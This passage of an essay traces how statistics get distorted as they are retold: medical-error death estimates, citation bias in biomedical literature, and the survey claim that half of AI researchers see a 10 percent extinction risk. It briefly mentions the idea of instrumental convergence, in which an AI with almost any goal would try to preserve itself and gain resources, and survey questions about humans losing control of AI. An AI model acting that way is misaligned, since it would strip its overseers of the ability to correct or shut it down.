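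Makary and Daniel acknowledge that their assumptions may limit the accuracy of the figure, but they believe the true number is higher, because records leave out some errors and the studies exclude deaths outside hospital. Both omissions are real, but they can't justify a number that is already too high for the deaths it does cover. Shojania and Dixon-Woods also warn against adding up separate tolls for every type of error, since the death of a patient who had both a missed diagnosis and a wrong drug dose could be counted twice.

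### What reviewers mean by "preventable"

In *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined the judgments on which these estimates depend. Fourteen specialists in internal medicine wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans. Counting every death the reviewers rated as at least possibly preventable gives 22.7 percent, almost four times the 6 percent they rated as probably or definitely preventable.

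The reviewers also disagreed about individual deaths, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. The overall rate can obscure such disagreement. Suppose ten doctors each read the same 100 records, and each calls six deaths preventable, but no two pick the same death. A study would report a rate of about 6 percent if it assigned one doctor to each record, but zero if it counted only deaths that a majority of the ten called preventable. People who classify AI incidents face the same difficulty.

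Hayward and Hofer then estimated that, with the best possible care, only 0.5 percent of the patients who died would have survived for three months or more in good condition. Many patients whose deaths seemed preventable were already close to death from something else.

Lucian Leape, who helped write the Institute's report and had worked on the New York study, criticized this result in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He objected that elderly veterans at seven hospitals do not represent the country, and that 6 percent of 111 deaths is about seven patients. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the 9 or 12 deaths behind the high estimates. The 0.5 percent figure is a statistical estimate rather than a count of patients, since 0.5 percent of 111 is about half a patient.

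Leape also argued that an error matters whether the patient had three hours or three years left, because hospitals study errors to protect future patients. Hayward agreed that a short life expectancy doesn't make an error unimportant. But readers told that errors killed 98,000 people probably imagine patients who would otherwise have recovered and gone home, and Hayward and Hofer gave good reason to doubt that picture.

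Finally, Leape pointed out that 6 percent was close to the 8 percent found in New York, and said it fell in the middle of the Institute's range. But two studies can find similar rates even when their reviewers disagree about individual cases, as the invented example shows. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give 715,000 to 776,000 hospital deaths a year for 2000 to 2010. Six percent of that is 43,000 to 47,000, which is near the bottom of the Institute's range.

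### Starting from the deaths

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with patients who died and asking whether better care would have saved them, instead of starting with admissions and looking for harm. This method produces much lower totals.

*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), a review led by Benjamin Rodwin, combined eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and found that 3.1 percent were preventable. In the United States, that rate would mean about 22,000 preventable deaths a year, including about 7,150 among patients expected to live more than three months. The 7,150 figure is based on the higher of two available rates, and the lower one would halve it.

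| Estimate | Starting point | US hospital deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, 1999 | Admissions | 44,000 to 98,000 |
| Makary and Daniel, 2016 | Admissions | 251,454 |
| Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016 | Deaths | About 25,000 |
| Rodwin's review, 2020 | Deaths | About 22,000 |

The low estimates are extrapolations too. Rodwin told Medical Xpress (2020) that the studies in his review came from Canada and Europe, and that American hospitals need more direct research. Some studies of deaths give higher rates. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites results from 6 to 27 percent. Doctors may also be reluctant to blame colleagues.

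Small samples of admissions also continue to produce high totals. Public Citizen's *Patient Harm Remains Pervasive in Hospitalized Medicare Patients* describes a federal report covering October 2018. Investigators linked 11 adverse events to deaths and judged seven of them preventable. They scaled the 11 up to 14,800 Medicare patients in that month. Scaling up the seven in the same way gives over 110,000 preventable cases a year among Medicare patients alone, though a patient might have died even without the event that contributed to the death.

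The totals in the low tens of thousands are better supported because they are based on thousands of deaths instead of a few dozen, and because the reviewers judged whether each patient could have lived.

### Whether a rough number does good

Defenders of the 1999 estimate can accept much of this criticism. AHRQ PSNet's *To Err Is Human*, a page from a US health agency, credits the Institute's report with putting medical mistakes on the public agenda "whether one believes these numbers or not". The Doctors Company's *Institute of Medicine Report* (2000) attributes the report's early results partly to the death figures. Those results included a presidential order to federal agencies, Senate hearings and a promise of legislation. Rodwin suggests that the alarm may have led hospitals to improve, which could partly explain why later estimates are lower.

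The underlying problem was real. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) reviewed eight studies with 74,485 patient records. In the typical study, adverse events occurred in 9.2 percent of admissions and 43.5 percent of those events were judged preventable, so about one patient in 25 suffered harm that better care could have avoided.

It is harder to know whether attention depended on the size of the number. An estimate of 25,000 deaths would still have far exceeded the 16,516 from AIDS, and journalists might have reported it almost as widely. Leape also saw a drawback to the shocking figure. He complained that the death toll "drowned out the primary message of the report", which was that injuries come from faulty systems rather than faulty doctors and nurses. Many doctors took the number as an accusation instead.

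The correction also hurt the case for safety work, which had relied heavily on the death toll. After Hayward and Hofer's study, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution ran the headline "Fatal Medical Errors Seem Overstated", and newspapers gave a new total of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths. Leape told colleagues that health executives and large purchasers of care had begun to question whether safety work was worthwhile, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). Hayward had drawn no such conclusion, and said the problem was "definitely big".

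Shojania and Dixon-Woods add that doctors who hear that they cause a third of hospital deaths will distrust the whole field. They also worry that a focus on deaths draws money away from painful but rarely fatal harms, such as pressure sores and most drug errors.

An unreliable starting number also makes progress impossible to judge. *We could cut 180,000 preventable hospital deaths a year* (Kiani, 2026) still uses the figure of 250,000 deaths from error. Kiani, who founded a patient safety organization, says hospitals could reduce preventable deaths from about 200,000 a year to 20,000 if they all adopted proven practices. If Rodwin's estimate is right, American hospitals are already close to that goal. A government that believed Kiani's starting figure could spend heavily on safety, count 22,000 deaths at the end and report a drop of about 90 percent, even if deaths had not fallen at all.

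The 1999 range probably did more good than harm. It came from a serious attempt to review patient records, the Institute published it as a range, and few people outside medicine had been paying attention to medical error. The case for the 2016 figure is weaker, because patient safety was already a well-known concern and needed a reliable measure more than another warning. The 70 percent failure rate may mainly lead managers to expect failure or hire consultants, and neither helps anyone find out which kinds of change work.

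Makary and Daniel proposed getting a better number by adding a question to death certificates about whether a preventable complication of care had contributed to the death. In an early trial of a similar idea, researchers asked doctors right after patients died in hospital whether the death was preventable, and 89 percent responded. Doctors would still disagree about what was preventable, so several independent reviewers would need to assess a random sample of the deaths.

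## How figures change as they are repeated

Mark Hughes wrote his paper on change programs to question a statistic, and other scholars then cited it in support of that statistic. Errors of this kind are common, at least in medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which reviewers checked about 32,000 statements against the sources they cited. It estimates that 16.9 percent of such statements are wrong in some way and 8 percent are seriously wrong, which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. One minor error turned "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into 42 patients. The 16.9 percent also includes claims taken from a review instead of the original research, which many reviewers count as an error even if the claim is right.

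The studies vary so much that the next one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. The average is lower than the 25.4 percent in Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, because the researchers changed the denominator, but a reader could easily mistake the drop for greater care among medical authors. Authors often cite the same source more than once, and some studies had counted each source only once. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the 28 older studies, the old estimate fell to 17.0 percent. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

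If 8 percent of retellings contain a serious error, and each author relies on the one before, the chance of at least one serious error after five retellings is about 34 percent. The error rate for newspapers and campaign groups could be quite different.

### A belief that grew through citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the medical literature. Many researchers believed that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, the muscles produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. This protein is known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, collected every English-language paper in the PubMed index that addressed the claim up to October 2007. He found 242 papers and 675 citations, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

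He then compared ten papers that reported original data. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibers in 28. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten papers.

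Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. He also describes other distortions:

- *Amplification* happens when authors cite reviews and other papers that have no data on the claim, so support grows without new evidence. Of all the chains of citations in the network, 95 percent run through four reviews by one research group.
- *Citation diversion* changes the meaning of a source. One team found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, and three later papers cited this as confirmation.
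- *Citation transmutation* turns a hypothesis into a fact. One team wrote that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the statement that they come before other damage.
- A *dead end citation* points to a paper that doesn't address the claim. Nine of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein appears early were of this kind.

Greenberg also asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded grant proposals and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invented support. The pattern could have arisen without bad faith. Greenberg suggests that many authors didn't know about the contrary data because no review mentioned it.

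He did not test whether the belief is true, and one claim can't show how common the pattern is. His count of 220,553 supportive "citation paths" and only 28 critical ones also needs care, because a path is any chain of citations. If one paper cites a second and the second cites a third, those two citations make three paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold while supportive paths grew 777-fold. The sevenfold figure is a better guide to how much support had grown.

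Corrections can spread in the same way. In *Academic Urban Legends* (2014), Ole Bjørn Rekdal looked into the story that spinach owes its reputation as a source of iron to a misplaced decimal point. Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* quotes the sentence that caught Rekdal's attention, in which a medical journal stated the story as fact in 1995 and cited a 1981 article by Hamblin. Hamblin had given no documentation for the story, and many other authors had repeated it. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), Rekdal showed that this supposed correction contains as many mistakes and unsupported statements as the tale it was meant to correct.

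The debunking may still have grown out of a real mistake. *The wrong old narrative* identifies a decimal error in a 1939 article in the journal Science, but that article was about dried peas and beans. The person who found the error thinks that Arnold Bender, an eminent researcher, may have misremembered it in the 1970s and so started the story about spinach.

### How "half of AI researchers" took shape

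The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction goes back to August 4, 2022. That day Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, published the first results of that year's AI Impacts survey, which had 738 respondents. Two questions in it produced a figure of about half:

- On the five-outcome question, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as an example.
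- On the control question, the median chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10 percent. Of the 162 people who answered, 81 gave 10 percent or more, which is exactly half.

The any-cause question did not, since its median was only 5 percent.

Grace's own summary shortened the wording to "x-risk" (existential risk) and "human extinction" in the main text and put the full phrase, with "disempowerment", in footnotes. She did report that 25 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, but none of the well-known retellings below mentions this group.

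Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, brought the figure to a large audience. In a talk on March 9, 2023, they said that 50 percent of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". This version keeps the cause named in the survey's control question but leaves out disempowerment, and it attributes the answers of 162 people to AI researchers in general. Harris then asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who made it see a 10 percent chance that everybody goes down. The talk was mostly about other harms, however. Raskin said that an AI outgrowing human control and killing everyone was a real concern, but told the audience that it was not what they had come to discuss.

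The same month, the television journalist Lester Holt interviewed the two men. In the broadcast transcript, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Holt cites the other question, reporting that nearly half of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This is close to the survey's finding but omits the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Raskin answered with the airplane comparison, which now illustrated a different result.

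On March 24 the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), an essay by the two campaigners and the historian Yuval Harari. The essay restored the mention of disempowerment, in brackets, but dropped the loss of control and referred only to "future A.I. systems". It also said that the survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of those surveyed gave this answer. Half of the 738 people surveyed would be 369, but 81 gave it. Respondents did not have to be senior, since students with a published paper qualified.

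On the same day, the campaigners' own organization, the Center for Humane Technology, published a recording of their talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023). Its summary keeps the loss of control and drops disempowerment, while the essay does the reverse, so the same number appears with two different claims.

A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark left out both phrases in an article for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and further down he wrote "half of all AI researchers".

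| Version | Whose opinion | Loss of control? | Disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control question, 2022 | 162 respondents | Yes | Yes |
| Harris and Raskin, March 9, 2023 | AI researchers | Yes | No |
| Harari and colleagues, March 24 | Over 700 academics and researchers | No | Yes |
| Center for Humane Technology, March 24 | AI researchers | Yes | No |
| Tegmark, April 25 | All AI researchers | No | No |

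The versions in the table were not each copied from the one before. The claim had been circulating since late 2022, before Harris's talk, and both the New York Times essay and Tegmark's article link directly to the AI Impacts page on the survey. Their readers could have checked the figure quickly, unlike people who wanted to trace the 70 percent failure rate.

The changes aren't equally serious. Replacing "respondents" with "researchers" hides that 83 percent of those invited did not take part. Leaving out disempowerment makes the answers sound more lethal than they were. Leaving out the loss of control also matters, because respondents gave lower answers when AI Impacts asked about AI overall.

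The comparisons also change the meaning. Passengers are in danger as soon as they board the plane, but the survey question was about future systems and set no deadline. Aircraft engineers have test results and crash records, and the astronomers in Tegmark's comparison can calculate an asteroid's path, but the survey respondents had no similar evidence to work from. The comparisons do show how serious a 10 percent chance is when everyone's life is at stake, but they also make the respondents' guesses seem better supported than they were.

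Reports based on earlier retellings distorted the source further. In May 2023, Manila Bulletin described the researchers as people that the campaigners Harris and Raskin "spoke to", when the researchers had actually answered a survey by AI Impacts.

### Fact-checks and their mistakes

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about AI (not the Margaret Mitchell who ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey), checked the claim in the spring of 2023 and found that the "half" was 81 people. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, from the same spring, cites her count and calls it "quite a stretch" to present 81 people as half of a profession with hundreds of thousands of members.

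The small number of respondents matters less than the low response rate, which Techdirt also mentions. If the 162 people were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 42 and 58 percent, however large the profession is, and a headline writer could still fairly call that "about half". But the low response rate means that the 162 may not resemble a random sample at all.

Techdirt makes some mistakes of its own. It describes the people AI Impacts contacted as conference attendees, but they were contacted because they had published papers at the conferences. It also treats the lack of peer review as evidence against the survey. AI Impacts points out that it had published the nearly identical 2016 survey in a peer-reviewed journal, and it has since published the 2023 survey in one too.

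The other check was Mathias Sundin's article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), published on May 9. Sundin rightly objected to generalizing from the respondents to the whole profession, but he gave the response rate as 4 percent. Dividing the 162 answers to the control question by the 4,271 people invited gives 3.8 percent. However, AI Impacts had assigned the extinction questions at random, so this calculation treats most respondents as having declined to answer a question they never saw.

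The correct rate is much higher. Of the people invited in 2022, 17 percent started the survey and 13 percent finished it, so the response rate for a question near the end must be between the two.

Sundin also overstated the claim he was correcting. His article sums it up as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", but someone who gives an outcome a 10 percent chance believes it probably won't happen. The next day Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, recommended the article as "worth reading", which gave the mistaken correction more credibility.

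AI Impacts is partly to blame. Grace's 2022 post mentioned the random assignment only in brackets near the end, and she now accepts that the post was terse. AI Impacts published a detailed reply on October 31, 2025, almost two and a half years after Sundin's article. According to the reply, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question in the 2023 round answered it, and 90 percent answered even the most-skipped question.

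By then, newer results were available from the 2023 round. The control question again produced a figure of about half, this time from a sample four times as large, but the five-outcome question no longer did.

### Errors that reassure

The 5 percent median is just as easy to distort, usually in a way that makes researchers sound less worried. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that the median does not mean that about 5 percent of people expect an extremely bad outcome, which would be "much less alarming". Nearly half of the respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more.

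People make this mistake even when they have just been told the correct unit. In a conversation posted online, a user asked a chatbot what share of machine learning experts see a greater than even chance of doom. The chatbot replied that most surveys of the field show much lower *median estimates*. The user then asked whether this meant that "only 5% or so" of experts agreed with it.

News reports made a different mistake with the 2023 results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* attributes the 5 percent to "the leading AI scientists" and describes the danger as AI that will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median for loss of control was 10 percent, so the article halves the estimate for the scenario it describes. It also exaggerates the outcome by leaving out disempowerment.

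The University College London (UCL) survey has had similar treatment. Its researchers asked what *one* thing most worried people about AI, and about 3 percent named existential risk. The website Intelligibberish reported this under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. The line below the headline accurately says that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their top concern. The headline drops the ranking and so makes a claim about how many researchers worry about extinction at all, which the UCL question can't show.

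The article also changes the population. It describes the 3 percent as a share of "the people actually building the systems", although the UCL team contacted preprint authors, some of whom only use AI in other sciences. It also reports that only 21 percent of AI researchers have heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and gain resources. That figure comes from Field's survey of 111 people, so it represents 23 people at most. The article generalizes from respondents to a whole profession, as did the claim Sundin criticized, although the two have opposite messages.

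Intelligibberish, writing in 2026, also leaves out the survey's date and uses the present tense. In April 2025, Tech Brew had warned its readers that the UCL team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Accurate numbers can give a slanted impression depending on how a writer groups them. In the UCL survey, 33 percent of researchers saw AI's benefits and risks as roughly equal. Tech Brew groups them with the 54 percent who saw more benefits, and describes the researchers on the whole as "optimistic or neutral". A writer could just as accurately group them with the 9 percent who saw more risks, and report that 42 percent do not think the benefits outweigh the risks.

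### What changes, and who gains

Nearly all of these errors change the unit, the population, a condition or the degree of certainty, and each can make a figure more alarming or more reassuring.

| What changes | More alarming | More reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 95 percent of *organizations* without a success became 95 percent of *pilots* failing | A 5 percent *probability* became 5 percent of *researchers* |
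| Population | Half of 162 respondents became half of all AI researchers | 3 percent of preprint authors became 3 percent of the people building AI |
| Condition | "Or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" disappeared | "Most" disappeared from "most worries you" |
| Certainty | An "unscientific estimate" of failed change programs became a "brutal fact" | Answers from 0 to 70 percent became "a 5% chance" |

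Widening the population helps anyone who wants a profession's authority behind them, so campaigners and skeptics both do it. Dropping "disempowerment" helps campaigners and gives editors a shorter headline. Added certainty helps people seeking money, such as scientists applying for grants or consultants looking for clients. Changing the unit can help either side, but it seems the most likely of these changes to be an honest mistake, since "5 percent" looks the same whether it is a share of people or a probability.

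A motive to distort doesn't prove that anyone did so on purpose. If Harris and Raskin had wanted the most frightening version, they probably wouldn't have left disempowerment out of their talk and then put it back in their New York Times essay. Dropping different phrases on the same day looks more like careless shortening. Holt kept his sentence short and still stayed close to the survey. He told viewers the number came from a survey, used "nearly half" instead of "half", and kept "extremely bad outcome".

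### Summaries and chatbots

Many people now meet these figures in summaries instead of articles or talks. Knowt's *The A.I. Dilemma*, a set of online study notes on the March 2023 talk, reduces the claim to half of AI researchers seeing at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. It omits loss of control from the statistic, though the next line mentions concerns about managing AI safely. An abstract of Tegmark's article in an online bibliography makes the claim sound more certain. Tegmark wrote that researchers *give* AI a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, but the abstract says they *acknowledge* one, as if they were admitting an established fact. Neither page indicates whether a person or a machine wrote it, and people make both kinds of error too.

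In the conversation about median estimates, the chatbot kept the correct unit and the human changed it. One exchange can't show how often that happens, and chatbots may well do worse with a longer text or a leading question.

Chatbots could also repeat a figure in a way that makes it look like new evidence. Kauk found that language models, when asked for their own estimate of existential risk from AI, answered about 10 percent. Their training text repeated the survey results many times, so their answer may partly reflect those results. A reader who counts the researchers and the chatbots as independent sources could be counting the same answers twice, much as authors in Greenberg's network cited several reviews that all relied on one laboratory's data.

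To test how well chatbots preserve the details, researchers could give several of them Grace's 2022 post, ask each for a hundred one-sentence summaries, and count how often the summaries include the loss of control, the disempowerment and the word "respondents". They could then ask journalists to summarize the same post and compare the results.
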